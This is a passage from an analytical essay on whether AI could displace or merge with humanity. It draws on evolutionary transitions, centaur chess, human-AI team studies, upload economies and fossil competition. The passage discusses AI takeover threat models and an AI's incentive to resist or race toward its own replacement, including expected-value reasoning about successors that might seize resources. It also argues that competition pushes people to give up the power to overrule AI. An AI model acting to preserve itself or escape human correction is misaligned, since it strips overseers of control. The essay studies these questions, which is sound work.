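Today's AI is much closer to the second case. The same few models serve millions of unrelated families, and people move to a new model when it comes out. Rainey notes that parents already pass on phones with their apps and subscriptions, but very little of a child's AI comes from the parents. He also accepts that at the start the AI would depend on people, but people would not fully depend on their AI.

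He nevertheless calls such a transition "imminently realizable". The law does seem achievable soon, but the evolution doesn't, because each round of selection on families takes a human generation, and developers would replace the AI many times in between. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Rainey's paper appeared, describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue.

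In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg consider an AI that doesn't reproduce. It would be spread across society, learning from people and influencing them in turn. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises the possible division of labour, in which humans would reproduce and provide energy, and AI would serve as the information hub. It mentions as early signs that AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, and that many rely on it to remember things and make decisions.

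These are signs of influence and dependence, which are not enough to make a new individual. People depend heavily on electricity, but they don't inherit a particular power station from their parents.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is more cautious about the present. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new component itself instead of merging with an outsider. Most components produced this way never become part of a new individual. Language, for example, has greatly changed human evolution, but people and their languages don't reproduce as a unit.

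But a product that originates within a lineage doesn't necessarily become its partner. Certain cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils each began as cells in one animal's body, but now spread from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages at their hosts' expense.

Rainey describes three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain it and keep the improvements, and it changes the conditions in which people evolve. He says that today's language models broadly fit this description. Without reproduction of the human-AI pair, however, they remain largely outside full Darwinian individuality.
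- **AI that reproduces in its own right.** This would be evolvable AI of the kind that concerns Müller and colleagues. Its lineages could form partnerships with people, but each side would need ways to punish or avoid partners that exploited it.
- **AI that parents pass to their children.** This is his proposal from 2023, and he considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

Rainey's most plausible example involves companies instead of families. If an AI stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the owners could produce a close descendant by copying the AI and recruiting new staff to work with it. Yudkowsky's objection that new companies only loosely resemble their parents would then no longer apply. Companies can multiply much faster than families, so selection could act on them sooner. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people according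 to how well they follow the AI's routines.

*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) stresses that Rainey is describing how people could recognise a transition, not predicting that one will happen.

A human-AI pair might also come to think as a unit without reproducing as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration. At the first, a person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing how they think. At the second, which is already common, the person relies on AI to organise information. At the third, which is emerging, each side responds to the other in stable routines. Some AI agents may reach the fourth, at which a shared record of past work affects what both sides do. At the fifth, which Shi lists as "not established", person and AI would jointly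 maintain and revise memories that both could use for many purposes. Heavy use isn't enough to reach this level. For example, a driver can be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still only an outside aid.

### What happened in chess

People can benefit from working with machines without becoming one organism with them. Chess has an unusually long record of human-computer teams because players began to partner with computers soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

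In June 1998 in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first major chess match in which each player had a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

At the time, the best people and the best programs were fairly evenly matched. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that he drew matches against two leading programs in 2003. A team could therefore combine a computer's accurate calculation with a person's judgement of long-term plans.

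In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let entrants use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that three grandmasters with computer support eliminated all but one of the opponents that relied mainly on computers. The remaining one, a team of two American amateurs called ZackS, won the tournament. Their skill at using chess software had mattered more than skill at chess. But an entrant running Hydra, a powerful chess computer, won the next tournament in the series.

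In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, judging both with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's moves, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by how small their errors were.

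The second result is probably the better measure of strength, because a move that differs from Stockfish's choice may be almost as good. However, the computers' best results came from test matches with more thinking time than the freestyle tournaments allowed. The comparison suggests that teams were at least competitive with computers alone, but it doesn't show that they were clearly better.

Human-led teams could still win several years later. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers finished a point ahead of the field in a two-month tournament with 30 entrants. In a 2017 tournament, a computer engine came first and the best human-led team came third.

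Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that engines had for years been too strong to benefit from human help. The human's main job had been to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Researchers have since given that job to software. Their combination of up to ten systems with different styles of play beat AlphaZero, a leading chess program, playing alone. The gap between people and machines has also grown very large. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes an engine that gave up a knight at the start of every game and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2.

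People therefore seem to have remained useful for roughly a decade after the best programs overtook the best players. The exact date when they stopped being useful is uncertain, because these tournaments didn't test the same program on the same hardware with and without a human, so a winning team may simply have had faster computers. Human ideas may have stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* includes a game in which a player prepared a new twelfth move that a human had inspired.

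avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passes on the writer Gwern's claim that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. One reader objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, unlike most human activities. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should then not have used chess as evidence that such teams had a future. Both points seem fair. Chess shows that a team's advantage can be temporary, but not how long it will last in medicine or politics.

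Humans kept their place in professional chess by excluding machines from the competition, while the teams that joined with machines mostly lost theirs. Professional players still compete for titles and prize money because the organisers ban computer help during play. Kasparov recalls predictions that people would lose interest in the game once machines could beat them, but they didn't.

### Human-AI teams in other work

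A much broader 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The effect depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on the people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but adding people lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination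 69 percent.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by checking them. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the person checking it wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct answers. These mistakes lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so the person must correct at least 45 percent of the AI's errors to make up for them. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the same rate of wrongful overruling lowers accuracy by almost 5 points, while correcting every error would raise it by only 1. Even a person who corrected every error would have to overrule correct answers about one-fifth as often to avoid making the results worse.

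The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they tested much weaker AI than people use today. Most also involved a single decision, such as a diagnosis. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, though few experiments included such tasks. A team might do better if the human and the AI each handled the parts of a job they were best at, instead of both judging the same question.

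Combinations of humans and AI did outperform people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A worker therefore has good reason to use AI even where an employer would do better using AI alone. If everyone acts on these incentives, people will first adopt AI to keep up with one another and later lose the work to it.

### Whether a joined human is displaced

One answer is that joining prevents displacement. If a human-AI individual reproduced through human births, it could not exist without people, so humans would not go extinct. Their numbers need not fall either. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that joined another cell, and they are now in almost every animal and plant. A single human cell can contain hundreds of them. People would also be part of whatever was dominant. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily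 be threatening, since in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life resulted.

The other answer is that people would lose their dominance by joining with their tools. Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that once selection acts on the combined whole, it makes no difference which part created the other. Control goes to the part best placed to coordinate the rest, and that might be the AI. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

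Even an essential role can end. In 2016, biologists reported that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides*, from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had them, but lost them after acquiring bacterial genes that took over a vital function. A human-AI company could drop its human members much more easily than a cell can lose its mitochondria, because it doesn't need human births to copy itself.

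The second answer is stronger if dominance means control over the decisions that shape the future. A person who can overrule the AI, change it or stop using it still has that control, however much they rely on it. Shi recommends designing AI systems so that users can reject or delete the system's additions to their thinking. But Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when the AI is better at a task, people who overrule it often make the outcome worse. Competition would then favour teams whose human members gave up that power. People could keep it only if they accepted doing worse or, like the organisers of chess tournaments, made rules that stopped others from gaining an advantage by giving it up. Mind uploading, which would turn people into software, might remove the difference in ability, but whatever displaces software could then displace them too.

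## Whether artificial successors would be displaced in turn

If software can displace people, better software might displace their artificial successors. Nobody can observe this yet, so writers assume some future technology and use familiar principles of evolution and economics to work out what would follow. Such arguments can show that an outcome is possible and what it depends on, but judging how likely it is also requires an estimate of how likely the assumptions are.

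### Competition among uploaded minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) used scenarios to attack what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. He objected partly that even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to study the question would live on one of the others and look back on a long run of progress.

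Bostrom's first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, begins with mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Uploaded people make copies of themselves, and researchers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload can then hire specialist suppliers to handle its arithmetic, its language and even the decisions about its own life. More efficient competitors gradually push out the uploads that prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be an economy more intricate than today's in which nothing is conscious. For Bostrom, the disaster would be that nobody was left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't think it would matter in itself that machines had replaced biological humans.

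He admits that a roughly human mind might be the most efficient combination of abilities, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it had trained with. But human minds evolved within the limits of neurons, and software has different limits, so there may be no niche for human-like minds.

In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but lose whatever makes their lives worth living. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because enjoying them was useful to their ancestors, but the fittest workers of the future might be those that do repetitive work without a break.

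People do not live like this now because, Bostrom argues, evolution has not yet adapted them to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, yet few men do. Average incomes can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and slow human reproduction has made that possible. But uploads could double their numbers in days, and a government that promised every copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

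Behaviour that uses up resources and seems useless survives in nature when it advertises an animal's quality, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that such signalling would preserve art or play. Much animal display exists to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would certify its abilities using fewer resources than any display. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own property.

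*Technology will destroy human nature* extends the argument from uploads to any technology that removes a constraint. Fish in dark caves lose their eyes, and Spiegelman's RNA lost most of its length once it only had to replicate. People might likewise shed their separate identities or fixed desires once technology made these optional. One reader correctly pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction, but Bostrom's explanation predicts this for a species that reproduces slowly and has only recently become rich.

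### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson reaches similar conclusions about population and wages but finds them less alarming. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that cheap copying would again make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. They would reproduce quickly and wages would fall, although total wealth should rise.

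Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), calls these emulated minds "ems". An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In an interview with Gizmodo, he explained what would then happen to pay:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of copies) + a premium

In *The Age of Em*, the wage of an em (an emulated human brain) is the rent on its computer plus a premium just large enough to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. If training costs £1 million and a million copies share the cost, it adds only £1 per copy over a career. The wage therefore falls close to the computer's rent, which could be far less than a human needs to live on. Humans still live comfortably on the margins of em society, so they lose their dominance but don't die out.

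The ems might not keep their position for long either. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) divides history into ages of foraging, farming and industry. Each transition took less than one doubling time of the old economy, and the new economy grew over a hundred times faster. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the em economy to double at least monthly, which would make it about 17 million times larger in two years. If that age ended after, say, 30 monthly doublings, it would last two and a half years. Three ages are very few to extrapolate from, but ems could be displaced this quickly if the length of an age depends on how fast its economy grows.

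The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that Hanson's ems are too human. He asked why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people wouldn't pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This is a strong objection, and it makes Bostrom's second scenario easier to reach, because employers could bring it about by choosing whom to copy, without any mutations.

*Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* instead questions the prediction of low wages. Ems might be able to surround the sun with energy collectors, and ordinary economics may not apply to a population with such vast new resources. But the new resources would probably only delay the fall in wages, because a population that doubles every month can use up a billionfold increase in about 30 months.

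Hanson considers it normal for changed descendants to replace their ancestors. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In general Darwinian theory, he says, a thing's descendants are any similar things it brings about that tend to bring about similar things in turn. Like Moravec, he counts future AIs as humanity's descendants because they inherit its culture.

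Readers replied that biologists use the word "descendants" more narrowly, and that applying it to AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them as people care about their children. Once built, these AIs also live alongside people, which makes them rivals as well as descendants. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that do the least harm to one's other descendants, and an AI that displaced people's children would do badly by that standard.

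### Preserving a niche for valuable minds

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that remain conscious and keep interests beyond work and reproduction. Competitors could drive them to extinction. Even if their numbers did not fall, Bostrom would regard their shrinking share of the world's wealth as a disaster, because they could have put the lost resources to better use.

One way to keep artificial successors from being displaced is to prevent competitors from arising. Careful checks on copying could make random mutations extremely rare, but minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and exchange parts. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure and copy themselves without limit, so competitors would exist from the start.

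Bostrom prefers to change which minds succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most useful. It would not have to favour eudaemonic minds everywhere. Unconscious robots could even benefit eudaemonic minds by creating so much wealth that a smaller share of it was worth more than all the wealth that existed before.

Eudaemonic agents could try to fund their own way of life without such a policy, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive agents might rob them or influence the law in their own favour, and the eudaemonic agents' values might drift. Each eudaemonic agent might also leave the others to fund the survival of their kind.

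A country that adopted the policy alone would risk falling behind its rivals. Suppose the policy leaves it 1 percent smaller relative to a rival in each period. Its relative size would fall to about 37 percent of what it was after 100 periods (0.99^100), and to 0.7 percent after 500. Selection between countries would then remove the policy, even though the policy had stopped selection among the country's own citizens. A government that foresaw this might abandon the policy long before then.

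Bostrom concludes that if competition does lead to this loss, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to limit competition below it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that included a way to enforce itself.

War might also lead to a singleton. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the winning coalition, and their allies could not turn on them after the victory. Less efficient agents would therefore not be certain to die out, as less efficient microbes in a test tube might be, because the agents could negotiate. But the winning coalition would be a singleton, which the survivors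 could have created without fighting.

A singleton would bring its own dangers. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom notes that when a country has stopped growing, others have eventually become strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no such competitor, and surveillance might also protect it from revolt. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts, without argument, that every attempt of this kind will fail.

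### Futures that nobody chose

Bostrom worries about the loss of what makes minds valuable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses a broader concept, an "evolutionary future", which leaves open whether the result is good or bad. He defines it as a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as an election. He cites the spread of farming as a historical precedent.

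Competition could change what agents want. Digital minds under pressure to work harder could lose their other interests, much as whales lost their feet. If they later gained the power to stop competing, they would choose a future based on values that competition had already changed. Competition could also establish practices that nobody could give up without falling behind, and these might last indefinitely if technology stopped advancing.

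Modern countries don't seem to be under that much pressure. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He suggests that technology currently changes too fast for selection to run its course at any one stage. If so, replacement would continue only as long as new inventions kept unseating whoever was ahead. A long period without them would give selection time to produce a lasting winner, though not necessarily one that anybody wanted.

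Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could allow an escape. A world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Without one, separate powers might coordinate, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s by rotating fishing spots and policing the arrangement themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

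Coordination between powerful states or AIs would be harder than in Alanya, because the parties would have to verify one another's promises. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program looked honest and passed its tests, but accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real weapons. A country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

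If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance of being met must accept a probability of at least 12.5 percent. To get below 1 percent, they would have to be almost 80 percent confident of each. These figures assume that humanity doesn't go extinct and that uncontrolled AIs don't seize power first. They would be lower if people could escape in a way Assadi hasn't considered. He doesn't recommend a particular probability, and argues only that ruling out such a future would be a serious mistake.

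### What it costs to keep one's values

The case for a defensive advantage is stronger if agents can compete at full strength first and act on their values later. Assadi traces this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, who in 2012 imagined two neighbouring civilisations spreading into an otherwise empty universe. One wants only to spread as fast as possible, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can spread almost as fast as the first if it delays creating those lives until it has nowhere left to expand.

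The second civilisation's probes would have to carry extra instructions, perhaps a billionth of their stored data. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, they would be about a hundredth of a light year behind the faster probes, far less than the differences chance would cause.

Even a much larger disadvantage may not eliminate a group if the period of expansion is short. Suppose the disadvantage is again 1 percent, and both groups can expand about a billionfold before they run out of room. If the leader doubles every period, this takes about 30 periods, and the disadvantaged group ends at 74 percent of the leader's size. If the leader grows by only 2 percent per period, the same expansion takes more than 1,000 periods, and the disadvantaged group ends at about 0.003 percent of the leader's size. How far the group falls behind depends on the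 size of its disadvantage relative to the growth rate.

There are physical reasons to expect the competition to end. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colonist takes up space. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies out of reach. If the universe were endless and full of unclaimed resources, even a handicap of one trillionth would eventually matter.

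When the free resources run out, the relative loss stops only if each group can hold on to what it has. If property is insecure, the more productive group can keep growing by taking the other's resources. A group that had to keep arming itself might never have resources to spare for acting on its values.

Shulman's argument also works only for values that a civilisation can act on later. A civilisation that wants happy lives eventually can postpone them and lose little, but one that refuses to use miserable workers or to attack its neighbours is at a disadvantage throughout the race, when a disadvantage does the most damage. A civilisation that waits must also be extraordinarily patient and keep its goal unchanged for billions of years.

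The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed Shulman's idea into a broader argument that the future will probably be good. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three of his premises and concludes that people should be deeply uncertain.

### Goals that do not drift

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could keep goals and institutions stable for extremely long periods. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written rules also fail to capture everything their authors meant. An AI could store a much fuller account of a set of values and apply it to new situations. It would not age, and its operators could restore an earlier version if its goals began to drift.

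Errors in storage would be a minor problem. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals, and between checks each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given position. If the AI goes by the majority, it gets that position wrong only when at least two copies have errors there, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, this falls to about 1 in 100 million. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from local disasters.

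These methods protect the record of the goals, but an AI could still come to interpret the same record differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that intelligent action could overthrow an otherwise stable institution, and the threat here is such action by a better AI with other goals. Error correction prevents internal decay, but keeping out a rival requires superior power, strong defences or an agreement.

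The argument about goals is more developed than the evidence that real societies could become this stable. *Weak point in "most important century"*, written by an advocate of the idea, calls its author's own main discussion of such "lock-in" "pretty hand-wavy". Stability could also be harmful. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive.

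### Whether an AI would build its replacement

An AI that pursued goals would have a reason to hesitate before building anything more capable than itself, because the new system might have different goals and be too powerful to stop. People face the same problem with AI now. Exact copies of the AI would be safer but would add no new abilities.

Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources and could double them by building a successor, but the successor might take everything for other purposes. An AI that wants the highest expected amount should build the successor only if the risk of this is below 50 percent. If more research could reduce the risk from 30 percent to 1 percent, the AI would gain by waiting, because the expected result would rise from 140 units to 198.

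Competition makes a higher risk worth taking. If rivals are about to build their own successors and would leave a cautious AI with 20 units, it does better to build at once at any risk below 90 percent. An AI with no rivals loses less by being careful, but one in a race may knowingly build something that is likely to replace it. People racing to develop AI have much the same incentives.

Bostrom suggests that, as a precaution, an upload that wants to improve itself could first make a copy and give it the power to reverse the changes if they turn out badly. But this works only if the copy can recognise a bad change and is still strong enough to undo it. Assadi doubts that AIs will find this easy. If they resemble larger versions of today's machine learning systems, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. They might then be able to build a successor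 before they can check it.

The risk also accumulates over a long line of successors. If each new generation has a 1 percent chance of losing the original goals, the chance that the goals survive 100 generations is again only 37 percent. Bostrom proposes that a singleton could require stricter checks as technology improves, so that the risk per generation approaches zero. The risk would also have to fall fast enough to keep the total low. If it halves with each generation, starting from 1 percent, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. If it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 and then 1 in 102, the goals have an even chance of being lost by the 99th generation and will almost certainly be lost eventually.

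Not every AI would resist replacement. One that cared about a goal but not about its own survival would welcome a successor that served the goal better. The old system would be gone, but the dominant system would still pursue the same goal. Other AIs might have no preference, or might have no say because developers decide when to replace them, as they do now.

### Endless replacement or a lasting successor

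Replacement can continue forever only if better designs always remain possible, someone always has a reason to build them, and whoever is in charge can never prevent it. The first successor could last if any of these conditions failed early enough. Technology might reach its limits, as in Harris's model, where programs that never redesigned themselves took over when fitness had an upper limit. A singleton or a reliable treaty could stop rivals from building better designs, or a strong defence could make those designs harmless.

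A long but finite series of replacements lies between these extremes. Suppose each new dominant system has a 10 percent chance of securing its position permanently. On average, ten systems would then hold the position, including the one that keeps it, and the chance that none of the first 50 secures it is about half a percent. Replacement would have a real chance of never ending only if the odds of securing the position shrank towards zero as the series went on, for example because each new technology made attack easier than defence.

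A lasting first successor would help people only if its goals included their welfare. The defences that protected it from later machines would also stop people from regaining their position. An AI indifferent to human welfare could last as long as one that left people a secure niche.

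## Evidence from the fossil record and from extinct human relatives

Nobody has seen one society of machines replace another, but the fossil record contains many groups that declined while others rose. This can happen because the better-adapted group gradually outcompetes the other, or because a disaster hits one of them harder. Palaeontologists once attributed most of these cases to competition, but fossils seldom show animals competing.

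### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods look like clams but are not closely related to them. Both live on the seabed and filter food from the water. Brachiopods were the more diverse group for over 200 million years, but clams have been more diverse since. The nineteenth-century naturalist Louis Agassiz took this shift as a sign that clams were superior, and textbooks presented it as the standard example of gradual replacement by competition.

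In *Clams and brachiopods* (1980), Gould and Calloway compared the numbers of clam and brachiopod genera (groups of closely related species) through time. The two numbers tended to rise and fall together, both before and after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. If clams had gradually driven brachiopods out, one number should have fallen as the other rose. The switch from brachiopods to clams came from the extinction itself, which devastated the brachiopods and did relatively little harm to the clams. Gould and Calloway acknowledged that part of the agreement between the two numbers might be an artefact, since periods that left more rock also left more fossils of both groups.

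In *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) estimated the rate at which new forms appeared separately from the rate at which old ones died out. During the mass extinction, the brachiopods' extinction rate was almost double the clams'. Although clams were already abundant, brachiopods began to recover about two million years later and diversified again in the Jurassic. The surviving brachiopod orders eventually returned to their earlier diversity, which is hard to explain if clams were keeping them out.

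Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues reported in 2015 that more new brachiopod genera appeared when clams suffered heavier extinctions, which suggests that clams had been holding brachiopods back to some extent. But the main cause of the switch was a catastrophe that clams withstood better. Machines could gain a position in the same way if a war or pandemic killed many people and left the machines running.

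### Two kinds of bryozoan

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which spread over rocks and shells. Their fossils offer unusually direct evidence of competition because they preserve cases where one colony grew over another. When colonies from two bryozoan groups, cheilostomes and cyclostomes, meet, the cheilostomes usually grow over the cyclostomes.

Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000), in *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, tested whether contests like these could explain the history of both groups worldwide. They used Lotka-Volterra-type equations, with diversity in place of the number of individuals. The model's results matched the fossil record once they added a mass extinction like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Cyclostomes lost diversity only slowly in the model because they had a low extinction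 rate.

A good match shows that competition could have produced the pattern, but other causes might have produced it too. *When fossil clades ‘compete’* (Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues, 2021) returned to the problem with 40,190 fossil records, more than twice as much data as Lidgard's earlier work, and a test from economics called Granger causality. One series of numbers "causes" another if its past values help to predict the other's future values. If cheilostomes were displacing cyclostomes, bursts of new cheilostome genera should have preceded a fall in new cyclostome genera or a rise in cyclostome extinctions.

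Lidgard and colleagues found no good evidence of either. The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates, which seemed to affect each other. The data favoured this explanation over no link by a factor of about 3.9, which is only moderate support. The two groups most likely suffered heavy losses together, whereas in a simple displacement one group would gain as the other declined. Changes in the mix of species at individual sites didn't predict the global rates either.

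Cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in diversity at the average site about 85 to 75 million years ago. Cyclostomes are still alive, and their worldwide diversity showed no sustained decline as cheilostomes continued to multiply.

### Dogs and cats in North America

The dog family provides better evidence that competition can eliminate whole groups. It appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies. Two of them, the hesperocyonines and the bone-crushing borophagines, are extinct. All living dogs, wolves and foxes belong to the third.

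Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015), in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, concluded that competition from other carnivores mattered more than climate or body size. They had about 1,500 fossil records of 120 species in the dog family, and 744 records of 115 species from five other families, including cats and bears. From these they estimated when each species appeared and died out, then tested whether one group's rates changed with the number of species in another. For extinction, a simplified version with one rival group is

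extinction rate = b × (1 + g × R)

where b is the rate without rivals, R is the number of rival species, and g is how much each rival raises the rate. If b is 0.2 per million years, g is 0.02 and there are 30 rivals, the rate rises to 0.32. If the rivals' rise was merely a coincidence, the value of g that best fits the fossils should be close to zero. A positive value is evidence of competition, although an unmeasured change that helped cats and harmed dogs could produce one too.

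According to Alisson (2015), *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*, borophagines started out smaller than hesperocyonines and grew larger, so the two canid subfamilies probably came to compete for the same prey, and hesperocyonine extinctions increased. Cats arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago, and extinction rates in both subfamilies rose with the number of cat species. The borophagines, which had numbered some 30 to 40 species, did not die out until about 4 million years ago, about 16 million years after the cats arrived. The surviving canid subfamily seems not to have suffered from the cats, probably because it lived differently enough.

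Later work makes the case less secure. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, warn that competition can't be inferred from overlapping patterns of diversity without evidence that the animals used similar resources. They also date the cats' arrival to about 10 million years ago, which would be too late to explain the much earlier rise in hesperocyonine extinctions. Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025), in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, considered whether species in the dog family overlapped in space and body form as well as in time. They found that competition within the family slowed the appearance of new species during its early expansion but did not raise extinction. This result doesn't settle whether competition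 from cats contributed to the extinctions.

Evidence about resource use can also count against competition as the cause of an extinction. Creodonts were meat-eating mammals that disappeared from North America while the ancestors of today's carnivores survived. *Dietary niches of creodonts and carnivorans of the late Eocene Cypress Hills* (Christison, Gaidies and colleagues, 2021) compared the teeth and body sizes of both groups at a site in Saskatchewan. The two groups' teeth worked in similar ways, but most of the creodonts differed too much in size from the carnivorans to hunt the same prey. Only the smallest creodont may have faced serious competition, so competition probably didn't cause the group's extinction.

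### Why bacteria are still here

Bacteria survived the evolution of far more complex organisms. The 2023 Scientific American essay *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that animals and plants created new niches without eliminating all the old ones. Some bacteria still live much as their ancestors did, and others moved into new niches such as the guts of animals. By a 2018 estimate, bacteria contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals together.

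The essay suggests that humans might likewise keep a niche beside intelligent machines. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so they might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. But the essay isn't generally optimistic. As in Bostrom's example of a country that protects eudaemonic minds, an AI-run country devoted to keeping its people happy would fall behind one that put more into resources and technology. The essay therefore advises people to stay economically useful.

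Bacteria have advantages that people lack. They reproduce quickly, live almost everywhere and do chemical work that plants and animals depend on. They have also lasted as a group even though countless kinds must have died out, whereas human survival depends on a single species.

Needing different resources from a newcomer also offers only limited protection. Machines that had no use for oxygen would have no reason of their own to preserve it. Early photosynthetic bacteria released oxygen as waste, which poisoned many of the microbes then alive, and the descendants of those microbes now live mostly in places without oxygen, such as deep mud. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) mentions that the same bacteria may have caused a global freeze, and that burrowing worms may have helped to wipe out the soft-bodied animals of the Ediacaran period. In these cases of niche construction,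 the newcomers did the damage by changing the environment, without having to compete for the same food.

### Introduced species

When people carry a species to a new place, biologists can often date its arrival and observe what happens next. Introduced species have caused many extinctions, mostly by eating native species. Freitas-Groff uses a 2004 study of island birds by Tim Blackburn and colleagues to estimate that each additional kind of introduced predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eating mammals, which might have competed with birds for food or damaged their habitat, did not raise that chance.

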